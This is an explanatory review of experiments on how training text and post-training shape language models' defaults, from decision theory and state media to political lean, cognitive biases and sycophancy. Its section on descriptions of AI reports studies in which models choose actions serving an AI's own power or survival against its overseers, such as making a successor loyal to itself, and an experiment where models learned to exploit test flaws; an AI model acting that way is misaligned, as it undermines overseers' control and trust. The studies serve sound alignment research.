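In another 2026 experiment, researchers changed a model's attitude to decision theory without training it on new arguments. They used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely, to train Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy gets one point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets two points and the other loses one. Evidential reasoning favours cooperation because a copy will probably make the same choice. Causal reasoning favours defection because it earns one point more whatever the other copy does.

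Kimi wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the researchers scored each response by how it would do on average against the other 15. Suppose that eight responses cooperate and eight defect. Their average scores are

Cooperate: (7 × 1 + 8 × −1) / 15 = −0.07

Defect: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 1.07

Training therefore favours defection, although 16 cooperators would each earn one point and 16 defectors would earn nothing. Responses that reasoned causally and defected scored higher, so causal reasoning also became more common.

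After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as correct when asked an open question. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, while two moved the other way. The researchers designed the task to produce the effect with few resources, and they warn that the pressure may be much weaker in ordinary training. Still, a researcher who looked for the source of this preference only in the pretraining text would miss it.

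For comparison, the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct. Each named functional decision theory in all 100 runs. That is a strong default on a disputed question, but it doesn't show overconfidence, because someone who finds a theory only slightly more convincing than its rivals would also name it every time. To test for overconfidence, researchers would have to check how much certainty the models' answers convey and whether their explanations of the subject include the disagreement. A survey of specialists would be a suitable baseline, though it couldn't show which theory is right.

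### African and Tibetan knowledge

Other researchers argue that models rank whole traditions of knowledge lower than others. For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) collected 112 outputs from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Ninety-six were stories about characters with different names. The other 16 were answers to four questions about development, which the researchers asked each model once.

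All four models briefly warned about the terms "developed" and "underdeveloped" world, then explained the difference with measures such as GDP, life expectancy and literacy. None mentioned Walter Rodney's theory that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment or cited the economist Samir Amin or the philosopher Frantz Fanon. Dambisa Moyo's criticism of aid appeared in one of the 16 answers, and only as evidence that a debate exists. McKenna and Tshuma conclude that the models treat Western frameworks as the norm and fail to recognise African scholarship as knowledge.

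The models left out African theorists, which could happen without any ranking. A short answer for a general reader might name no theorists, and the paper doesn't count how often the models cited European or American ones. The question about the "developed" and "underdeveloped" world itself contains a ranking, so some of the ranking in the answers came from the question's wording. One answer from each model to each question isn't enough to establish how the models answer by default. The study also didn't measure any training text, and the paper describes its findings as suggestive.

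Some of the omissions may be justified. An answer about which policies reduce poverty should follow the evidence on those policies, whoever collected it. Leaving out Rodney is harder to defend in an answer about why some countries are poorer, because his theory is one of the main proposed explanations. A researcher could count how often each tradition appears in a few hundred answers to neutral prompts, then compare those counts with reference works on the same question by specialists from several regions, including Africa.

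*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) makes a related comparison for facts, matching claims in models' answers about eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The gap between the two was significant for five of the countries, and the paper concludes that models miss knowledge that hasn't been presented in English. This gap in coverage could lead to a ranking, but it is not itself a ranking.

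In *TreeProbe*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models replace one tradition with another. They produced 3,289 multiple-choice questions about Tibetan medicine, each with a correct answer based on a classical Tibetan text and three wrong answers. One wrong answer misapplies Tibetan concepts. The other two come from doctors of Chinese medicine and biomedicine, who read a neutral description of the case and gave the most likely answer in their own system.

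Without a worked example, the six models averaged between 41% and 61% correct, where guessing would give 25%. To find out whether the errors lean towards other traditions, Zhang and colleagues define a drift score:

Drift = log [ (C + B + 0.5) / (T + 0.5) ]

C, B and T are the numbers of wrong answers drawn from Chinese medicine, biomedicine and Tibetan medicine itself. The authors interpret any score above zero as drift towards outside traditions. That threshold is too low. Two of the three wrong options come from outside, so a model that chose among them at random would pick an outside option twice as often as the Tibetan one. With 100 errors of each kind, such a model would score log(200.5 / 100.5) = 0.69. Only a score clearly above 0.69 would be evidence of drift.

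Zhang and colleagues report that when models are asked what Tibetan medicine teaches, some drift more towards biomedicine and others towards Chinese medicine. They attribute this partly to the makeup of the pretraining data, but their experiment didn't vary that data. A biomedical answer to these questions is wrong even if biomedicine treats the disease better. If a patient asks which treatment works, the answer should be judged against clinical evidence, and a preference for biomedicine may well be justified.

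### Telling slant from a justified judgement

A researcher can't tell whether a default is justified without deciding what "better" means. For advice, the obvious standard is how well things turn out. Comparing how often a model recommends a way of reasoning with how often it works best can mislead, because the model that looks more slanted may give better advice. Suppose that analysis leads to the better decision in 60% of cases, and nothing in the case descriptions shows which ones. A model that always recommends analysis is right in 60% of cases. A model that recommends it at random 60% of the time is right in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

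The researcher therefore needs cases whose descriptions show which approach works better. A hypothetical test might have 100 cases that favour analysis, such as reviewing an unfamiliar contract, and 100 that favour intuition, such as a quick decision by someone with years of practice and reliable feedback.

| Approach that works better | Model recommends analysis | Model recommends intuition |
|---|---|---|
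| Analysis | 95 | 5 |
| Intuition | 45 | 55 |

The model wrongly recommends intuition in 5% of the cases that favour analysis, and analysis in 45% of the cases that favour intuition. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 29 to 51. Difficulty alone should produce more balanced errors.

Making one kind of error more often can be reasonable if the other kind does more harm. If wrongly trusting intuition could lose someone their savings, while unnecessary analysis would waste an hour, a careful adviser should lean towards analysis. The two sets of cases should therefore have similar stakes, or the researcher should account for the harm of each error in the score.

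Another method is to remove the reason for a preference and see whether the preference remains. De Neys and Raoelison did this by describing the intuitive and reflective reasoners as equally accurate. The $1,001 version of Newcomb's problem similarly removes the financial advantage of taking one box. But a preference that remains might have a different justification. For example, a person who deliberates may be better able to explain a decision to colleagues, so a follow-up test could state that both reasoners explained their decisions equally well.

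If a model calls analysis "more mature", a researcher can ask it to define "mature". The model might answer that analytic reasoning develops later in childhood. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that a person who relies on analysis is wiser, so a model that infers this has added an evaluation that the evidence doesn't support.

Even a well-supported judgement may have an unreliable origin. A model could learn a correct ranking only because its pretraining text repeated it, and would then probably have learned the opposite ranking just as easily if the text had repeated that instead. Evidence that a model's default ranking is justified therefore doesn't rule out the text as its cause.

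## Adding and removing text to test what causes a default

Researchers test whether a body of text caused a default by training two models, one with the text and one without it, and asking both the same questions. A match between a corpus and a model, like the one Ceron and colleagues found, can't show that the text caused the default. But if the two models have the same architecture, other data and later training, any difference in their answers comes from the text or from chance. Chance matters because training usually starts from random values and takes the data in random order, so even two runs on identical text produce slightly different models.

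Researchers can train both models from scratch or continue training an existing model. Training from scratch lets them remove text as well as add it, and spread the added text through the whole corpus. But it takes a lot of computing time, about 20,000 hours on H100 chips for each model that Tice and colleagues trained in their experiment on descriptions of AI. Continuing to train an existing model takes much less, but researchers can't remove text that the model has already trained on. The new text also comes last, when it tends to have more influence.

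Either method needs a suitable comparison. Suppose a model favours analysis over intuition in 70% of its answers, and this falls to 55% after further training on 10,000 documents that rank intuition higher. If 10,000 neutral documents about the same subject would have lowered it to 66%, the ranking accounts for 11 of the 15 points, and the other four come from the subject matter or the extra training itself.

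### Partisan news and forums

In an early experiment of this kind, Feng, Park and colleagues continued training two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2 (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023). They used six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text, each from news outlets and from Reddit. They then scored the models on the Political Compass Test, which places social and economic views on scales from −10 to 10.

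Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The clearest case was RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Adding more text, or repeating it more often, didn't push the model to either extreme. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's lean from its original pretraining is hard to alter.

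The text also affected tasks that didn't ask for an opinion. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit posts did better on hate speech against Black people than the one trained on right-leaning posts (89.8 against 88.0 out of 100), but worse on hate speech against white people (85.1 against 86.9). In a test on misinformation, models tended to be more lenient towards outlets that shared their lean. These differences are small, but they came from fairly ordinary text, since the researchers had removed hateful posts and used established news outlets.

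### Chinese state media

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies to trace the influence of government-controlled media on commercial chatbots. Only the third changed a model's training text. The others tested whether the same process could explain how commercial models behave.

The first study looked for state media in CulturaX, an open collection of web text with 189.5 million Chinese-language documents. The researchers compared these with two sources: news articles scripted by the state, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion website, explains the method. A program split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and calculated how similar its sequences were to those of the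 state articles. If no sequence repeats within a document, the measure is

similarity = k / √(n × m)

where n and m are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and k is the number they share. A document counted as a match at 0.2 or above, so two articles with 500 sequences each would need to share at least 100.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. That is 41 times the share of CulturaX that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned plenums, the meetings of the Party's Central Committee, 24% matched. Clark and Kiderra report in *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who tried to exclude state media by blocking those sites would therefore miss most of it. However, the method detects shared wording, so some of the matching pages may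 have quoted an official article to criticise it.

The second study tested whether commercial models had trained on such text. The researchers gave each model the first half of each of 2,000 distinctive phrases, 1,000 from state media and 1,000 from general web text, and compared its continuation with the real ending. The models completed 3% to 10% of the state media phrases, at least as often as they completed the web phrases. Newer models completed more, but according to *Memorization Evidence*, the researchers also gave them extra instructions and let them write up to four times as much, so newer and older models are hard to compare. A model can also memorise a slogan without adopting the view it expresses.

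#### The experiment

In the third study, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other news from state-controlled outlets and a third on general Chinese web text from CulturaX. They then asked each version about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and counted how often it gave a more favourable answer than a version without the extra pretraining. If the text had no effect, this would happen about 50% of the time. After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, it happened nearly 80% of the time for questions in Chinese.

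*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the researchers in Good Authority, gives an example. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the model at first replied that it was, with power concentrated in the central government. After training on state-coordinated documents, it replied that China was a democratic country.

Scripted news alone doesn't explain the 80%. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, including the general web text. The general text may have had this effect because CulturaX contains state media, or because any further training on Chinese text has some effect. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state media and then general text. The difference between the effects of scripted news and general text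 is a better estimate of what the scripts contributed, and it is smaller than the gap between 80% and 50%.

The figure also counts comparisons without measuring the size of the difference in each. A model that became slightly more polite about the government in four answers out of five would score the same as one that reversed its view of Chinese democracy in just as many answers. The researchers also advise interpreting the result cautiously because they added the new documents at the end of training. The result shows that state media can shift a model's evaluations, but not how much the same articles shift them when they make up 1.64% of a much larger corpus.

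The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese, but it also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they used the difference between languages to look for the same influence there. If those models had learned from Chinese state media, they should write more favourably about China when questioned in Chinese than in English.

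#### The audits and the comparison of countries

The fourth and fifth studies found that pattern. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in the two languages, and rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that weren't about China, the result was no different from chance, so the model wasn't simply more positive in Chinese. LLM judges' ratings showed the same tendency in other models and in answers to real users' questions.

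These audits are correlational, because switching languages changes more than the share of state media in the relevant text. Chinese writers with no connection to the state may also think better of the Chinese government than English-language writers do. A model might infer that someone writing in Chinese supports the government and tell that person what they want to hear. Developers may also have done less post-training on political questions in Chinese. The questions about other subjects don't rule out any of these explanations.

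The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. For each country, the researchers asked about 135 political questions in both English and that language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the answer in English. In countries with a free press, answers in the two languages differed little.

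The pattern makes it less likely that the Chinese result was peculiar to China. But press freedom tends to be associated with other things, such as wealth and the amount of text available in a language, and the researchers call this result correlational. They found the same relationship when they repeated the study with newer models. *Cross-National Audit* notes that the new version leaves out questions that a model refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the models' scores are based on different sets of questions.

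### Descriptions of AI

Tice and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so they could remove text from the training data as well as add it. They tested whether stories and articles about dangerous AI make models behave like the AI they describe, an effect called self-fulfilling misalignment. They counted an action as misaligned if it served an AI system's own power or survival against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

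Researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most documents about AI, about 9% of the corpus, and repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the total the same. The third and fourth used the ordinary text plus artificial documents, such as news stories, textbook chapters and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. AI systems chose misaligned actions in one set of these documents and aligned actions in similar situations in the other.

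The researchers tested the models with 4,174 short scenarios that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers or to the AI system designing it. The artificial documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks, and none of the documents covered them. These held-out scenarios test whether a model learned something more general than answers to particular questions. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

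| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% |

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, since both models received about the same amount of extra text on the same subject. The models differ by 42 percentage points on the scenarios the documents covered and by 34 on the others. So the choices the documents described affected the model's own choices, and the effect extended to new scenarios. But all the scenarios came from writing about AI safety and had the same format, so this is evidence of generalisation only within one subject.

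Nearly all of that difference came from the positive documents. The negative ones raised the misaligned share by six points where they covered the scenario and had no effect elsewhere. A simple mixture of sources can't explain this. If the positive documents lowered the share from 45% to 9% by replacing part of the mixture with text that always chooses the aligned action, their weight w must satisfy

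(1 − w) × 45% = 9%

which gives w = 0.8. Negative documents with the same weight would raise the share to 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 100% = 89%. The researchers found 51%.

The prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant, which may have made it less likely to draw on stories about villains. It may also matter that many of the positive documents described an AI system considering the misaligned action and rejecting it. The scores of 45% and 51% are also hard to interpret because both are close to the 50% a model would score by choosing at random between two actions. The negative documents may have made the model's choices slightly more random without making it favour misaligned actions.

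The effect of removing text is harder to interpret than that of adding it. The filter took out neutral discussion of AI along with the negative stories, and Tice and colleagues say the resulting model probably knew little about the considerations in the scenarios. Its lower score could come from seeing fewer bad examples or from seeing less about AI in general. The researchers also trained only one model per condition because of the cost, so their error bars cover eight ways of presenting each question, including both orders of the answers, but not the variation between training runs. A difference of 42 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of six points could be.

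#### After post-training

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt instructing them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the positive documents chose the misaligned action in 9% of the scenarios that the documents covered, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text. That gap of 25 points was down from 36 points between the base models.

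After post-training, the model trained with the negative documents did better than the model trained with ordinary text. The researchers suggest that many bad examples in pretraining may make bad behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, the slant of a corpus doesn't reliably predict which of two finished assistants will do better.

In further experiments, the researchers added about a tenth as many documents, either during midtraining or in a short stage after it. The later the text was added, the more it affected base models, in both directions. Late negative documents, unlike those spread throughout pretraining, also left the assistant more misaligned after post-training. With positive documents, the misaligned share after post-training was 13.2% if they were present throughout and 15.2% if they were added only at the end. With one run per condition, this difference could be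 due to chance.

### Can later training remove the effect?

Before these results, the AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that self-fulfilling misalignment was unlikely to matter much in practice. The group had published a scenario in which AI systems turn against people, and some critics said such stories could bring about what they described. The group replied that post-training has far more influence on a model's values than pretraining does. Anthropic's Claude, for example, behaves like the assistant it was trained to be, not like the robots of science fiction. The group expected post-training to matter even more as developers spent a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning.

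In an Anthropic experiment cited as evidence, documents describing Claude as a frequent reward hacker made Claude more likely to exploit flaws in a test. The group objected to treating this as a serious risk because the documents came in a separate round of training after pretraining, which made them much more prominent than ordinary web text. Most kinds of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour also sharply reduced the effect. The group added that any one story is a tiny part of a corpus.

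Tice and colleagues answer the first objection well. Their documents were spread through pretraining and still had a large effect, and removing ordinary text about AI changed the model too. They answer the second objection only partly. The benefit of the positive documents survived post-training, but the harm from the negative documents did not, unless those documents came late. This result is closer to what the AI Futures Project predicted about misalignment. The post-training was also fairly mild, since its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse by people and it included no reinforcement learning.

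Baines, Bostock and colleagues later tested stronger opposition in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), where they trained models to choose ships for trading voyages in a fictional world. They first trained one model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that put profit above the charter, it did so only 13% of the time, though it still described and endorsed the charter when asked about it.

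Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The setting is artificial, and the 2% of examples showed the model exactly what to do in the situations the test used. Still, Baines and colleagues' results make it hard to argue that a default from earlier text will generally survive post-training that contradicts it. It seems much more likely to survive where post-training doesn't address the question.

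Many developers probably have no reason to correct a preference for analysis over intuition, and may not know that it exists. Annotators who share the preference could even strengthen it. Tice and colleagues' main experiment used about 5.5 billion tokens of artificial documents, roughly 100,000 times the length of a short novel, so it can't show what effect one story has. But thousands of writers repeat the ranking of analysis above intuition, so the argument that a single text is too small a part of the training data to matter doesn't apply here.

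### From governments and AI systems to rankings of ideas

The experiments show that evaluations in training text can change the evaluations a model produces and the choices it makes. Applying this result to ways of reasoning requires some caution, because the experiments used text about other subjects. Tice and colleagues trained a model on documents in which AI systems face decisions, then told it that it was an AI assistant, so it could do well by imitating the AI systems in the documents. A sentence such as "analysis is more advanced" has no character to imitate. State media repeats the same phrases about named leaders and institutions, whereas writers who prefer analysis express that preference in many different ways.

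An experiment on political arguments comes closer to showing how models rank ideas. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had language models debate simulated users over five turns and recorded how often the models accepted the users' arguments. In one version, left-wing and right-wing users defended the same position for different reasons. For example, one might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and the other because the state is overreaching. The models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing user's argument.

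The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the same model on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. They used 52,304 articles on subjects that both encyclopedias cover. Qwen3-8B accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 points more often than right-wing users' after training on Wikipedia, but 1.2 points less often after training on Grokipedia. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia.

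So training on encyclopedia articles, which gave the model no role to play, changed which arguments it treated as acceptable. This makes it more plausible that text praising analysis could make a model more likely to accept analytic arguments. But Wikipedia and Grokipedia differ in their facts, sources and style as well as their political slant, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Elbouanani and colleagues also tested the effect of training in only one model family.

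Small amounts of human writing can have a similar effect. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions and answers from think tank websites, 147 from right-leaning think tanks and 92 from left-leaning ones. Both versions shifted in the expected direction. This matters because most of the documents in the experiments on AI were artificial, and the models might have responded to something peculiar about them. But the two sets differed in size and subject, and each result comes from a single run.

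An evaluation's effect may also depend on what else the text contains. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's rules out of the fine-tuning examples and tested whether the model would still follow them. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two rules 19% of the time without the documents about the charter and 53% of the time with them. A smaller model improved less, from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank when they replaced documents that showed models following the two rules with documents that only described the rules. By analogy, the statement "analysis is more advanced" might affect a model's advice less than many stories in which the careful planner succeeds and the person who trusts a hunch regrets it.

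#### A direct test for ways of reasoning

To test whether training text affects how a model ranks analysis and intuition, a researcher could write three sets of documents with the same facts about both. One set would rank analysis higher, one would rank intuition higher and one would rank neither. The neutral set controls for the subject and the amount of extra training. Including both slanted sets matters because positive and negative text had unequal effects in Tice and colleagues' experiment. A model that already favours analysis may also change little when trained on more praise of it.

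The researcher would then add each set to the training of the same base model, with several runs per set. These invented figures show how often the resulting models favour analysis on neutral prompts:

| Added documents | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank analysis higher | 78% | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| Rank neither higher | 71% | 66% | 70% | 69% |
| Rank intuition higher | 60% | 65% | 61% | 62% |

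The documents that praise analysis raise the rate by 8 points compared with the neutral set. The variance between runs is 7 in each row, so the standard error of the difference is √(7/3 + 7/3) = 2.2 points. With so few runs, the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way, from 2 to 14. With only one run of each kind, a researcher could have found a difference as small as 3 points (74% against 71%) or as large as 13 (79% against 66%), and would not have known how far it was from the true difference.

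The test should include prompts that the documents don't cover, such as a request for advice about a job offer, and prompts in other languages. If the ranking affects only answers to direct questions about analysis and intuition, the model may have learned to state the ranking without applying it. The researcher should also repeat the measurements after post-training, since base models are hard to question and most people use assistants.

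Adding documents shows how such text can affect a model, but not whether the rankings already on the web caused an existing default. Testing that would require training from scratch on a corpus without them. Deleting every passage that ranks analysis above intuition would also remove much of what the corpus contains about either, a problem Tice and colleagues had with their filter. Rewriting the passages would avoid this. For example, a program could cut "which is more advanced" from a sentence and leave its description of working memory intact. If models trained on the rewritten corpus showed a weaker default across several runs, the rankings would be at least part of the cause.

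## Separating the effects of pretraining and later training

A researcher who finds a default in a finished model usually can't retrain that model on different text, but can still ask which stage of training the default came from. De Neys and Raoelison couldn't answer that for ChatGPT because they had no base model to compare it with. Researchers with access to earlier versions of a model use three study designs.

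### Three designs

The simplest way to separate the two effects is to ask a base model and its post-trained version the same questions. Both have the same pretraining, so any reliable difference comes from post-training. This works only if the base model can answer the questions, and it doesn't distinguish between the stages of post-training.

Testing the checkpoint from each stage of training shows in more detail when a model's framing changed. If a model favours analysis in 55% of its answers after pretraining, 72% after SFT and 73% after DPO, nearly all of the change after pretraining happened during SFT. But the same SFT data might have had a different effect on another base model.

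Cross-tuning tests this. A researcher takes two base models and two instruction sets (collections of example answers for SFT) and trains each base model on each set. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, introduced the method. These invented figures show how often each of the four resulting models favours analysis:

| | Instruction set X | Instruction set Y |
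|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 80% | 74% |
| Base model B | 60% | 54% |

If developers had released only A with X and B with Y, a researcher would see a 26-point gap but couldn't tell how much of it came from the base models and how much from the instruction sets. The other two combinations make it possible to separate the two effects. The two versions of A average 77% and the two versions of B average 57%, so the base model accounts for 20 points. Set X averages 70% and set Y averages 64%, so the instruction set accounts for the remaining six.

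The effects may also depend on each other. If B scored 70% with set Y instead of 54%, switching from X to Y would lower A's score by six points and raise B's by 10. The average would rise by only two points, which on its own would make the instruction set look unimportant.

### Cognitive biases in OLMo and T5

Itzhak and colleagues cross-tuned the open models OLMo-7B and T5-11B and tested them for 32 cognitive biases. Most of the tests compare a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a misleading one. In the anchoring test, the model plays a manager who decides what share of resources to give to a project. The neutral prompt asks only for the share, while the misleading one first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the misleading prompt shifts the model's answers in the direction it typically shifts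 people's, and negative if it shifts them the other way.

The researchers chose these models because their existing fine-tuned versions had opposite biases in some tests. One of these tests measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is instead of whether the conclusion follows. On valid arguments, the fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50.

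OLMo's instruction set was Tulu-2, which consists of conversations between users and assistants. T5's was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained each model on each set three times, with a different random seed each time, which produced 12 models. The seed controls the random parts of training, so comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much a score varies by chance.

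Scores for some biases varied a lot with the random seed used in training. The three copies of OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Averages over the three seeds were more reliable. Across the 32 biases, these averages correlated with the scores of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

#### Grouping the models by their biases

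To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues wrote each model's scores as a bias vector, a list of 32 numbers. They then sorted the vectors into two groups, first by base model and then by instruction set, and measured how well each sorting fitted. One of their measures is the silhouette score. For each model it compares *a*, the average distance to the others in the same group, with *b*, the average distance to those in the other group:

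s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An average score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near zero means that they overlap.

| Models grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |
| Instruction set | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| K-means | 1.203 | 1.334 | 0.104 |

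The K-means algorithm looks for two natural groups without information about how the models were trained. Grouping by base model did as well as K-means and significantly better than chance, while grouping by instruction set did not. The researchers also tried longer vectors with 6,000 scores for individual scenarios. Both groupings then beat chance, but grouping by base model still had the higher silhouette score, at 0.066 against 0.034.

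These are all low scores. Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, and models with the same instruction set about 4% closer. The base model was therefore the better predictor, but it left most of the variation unexplained. The averages for single biases also show that it didn't always dominate:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
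| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Information bias | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The framing effect and belief bias depended mainly on the base model, but loss aversion depended on the instruction-tuning dataset. Information bias, the tendency to seek information that can't affect a decision, was strong only in T5 trained on Flan.

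To save computing time, Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. Either shortcut could have weakened the instruction data's influence. On valid arguments, for example, their Flan-trained T5 had a belief bias of 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the original. But the base model was also the better predictor in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had fine-tuned in full.

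The result doesn't show that pretraining text caused the biases, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. Cross-tuning can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the text.

#### Latent and observed bias

Before fine-tuning, neither OLMo nor T5 showed much belief bias on valid arguments (they scored 0.04 and −0.03). After training on the same instruction data, they showed biases in opposite directions. Itzhak and colleagues explain this by distinguishing latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from observed bias, which is how that latent bias appears in its answers. In their view, fine-tuning mostly brings out biases whose direction pretraining has already set.

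The scoring models that RLHF uses to judge answers may also inherit preferences from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that scoring models built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in their values, even when the source and amount of preference data are the same. A slant from pretraining could therefore affect an assistant twice, through its own base model and through the scoring model's.

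### Misleading hints in base models

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave the base and post-trained versions of five models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. In one test, the cue is a wrong answer suggested by the user. In another, it is a fake earlier reply in which the model has already chosen the wrong answer. A model "flips" if it answers correctly without the cue but gives the suggested wrong answer with it.

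The table shows how often each model flipped, calculated from the paper's counts. It covers only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue and then either answered correctly or flipped on when given the cue.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% of 3,173 | 47% of 12,686 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6% of 3,987 | 32% of 16,458 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% of 1,437 | 50% of 11,290 |
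| OLMo 2 7B | 7.6% of 3,707 | 65% of 11,046 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% of 10,248 | 24% of 15,583 |

Four of the base models rarely followed the cue. Qwen's was different, possibly because its developers had used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. The researchers couldn't test this explanation, but using earlier models this way means that a habit one model acquires in post-training can enter the pretraining text of the next, so the two stages aren't always separate sources of a model's habits.

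For OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues also tested the checkpoints between stages. Before SFT, the model flipped on 5.3% of all the questions it could answer without a cue, and after SFT it flipped on 57.7%.

#### The signal inside the model

The researchers then looked for a direction in each model's activations that separated the questions on which the model flipped from those on which it didn't. They measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a random question from the first group scores higher than a random one from the second, where 0.5 is chance. In the post-trained models, the AUROC was 0.20 to 0.31 higher for these directions than for random ones.

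Most of the base models flipped too rarely for the same test, so Gupta and colleagues checked whether a base model's activations could predict which questions its post-trained version would flip on. In the four families other than Qwen, adding the cue to the prompt improved the prediction by only 0.01 to 0.09. They conclude that post-training strengthens the signal three- to fivefold.

That multiple is rough because the figures for base models exclude what can be predicted from the question alone, such as from its difficulty, while those for post-trained models include it. The kind of cue also mattered. When the user suggested an answer, the base models' activations predicted the flips with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.54 when the researchers removed the suggestion. The post-trained models reached 0.83. So the suggestion clearly affected the base models' activations, even though it seldom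 changed their answers.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a similar trace in Llama 3.1 8B, the base model that flipped least. It examined attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some of the heads that carry a user's opinion already did so in the base model. The average effect of the ten strongest rose from 0.051 to 0.116 with post-training, but the researchers selected those ten by their strength in the post-trained model, which favours heads whose effect had grown. Across all such heads, the effect grew by a factor of about 1.3.

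### How firmly a model holds its answer

A flip rate depends on both the influence of the suggestion and the model's confidence in its own answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

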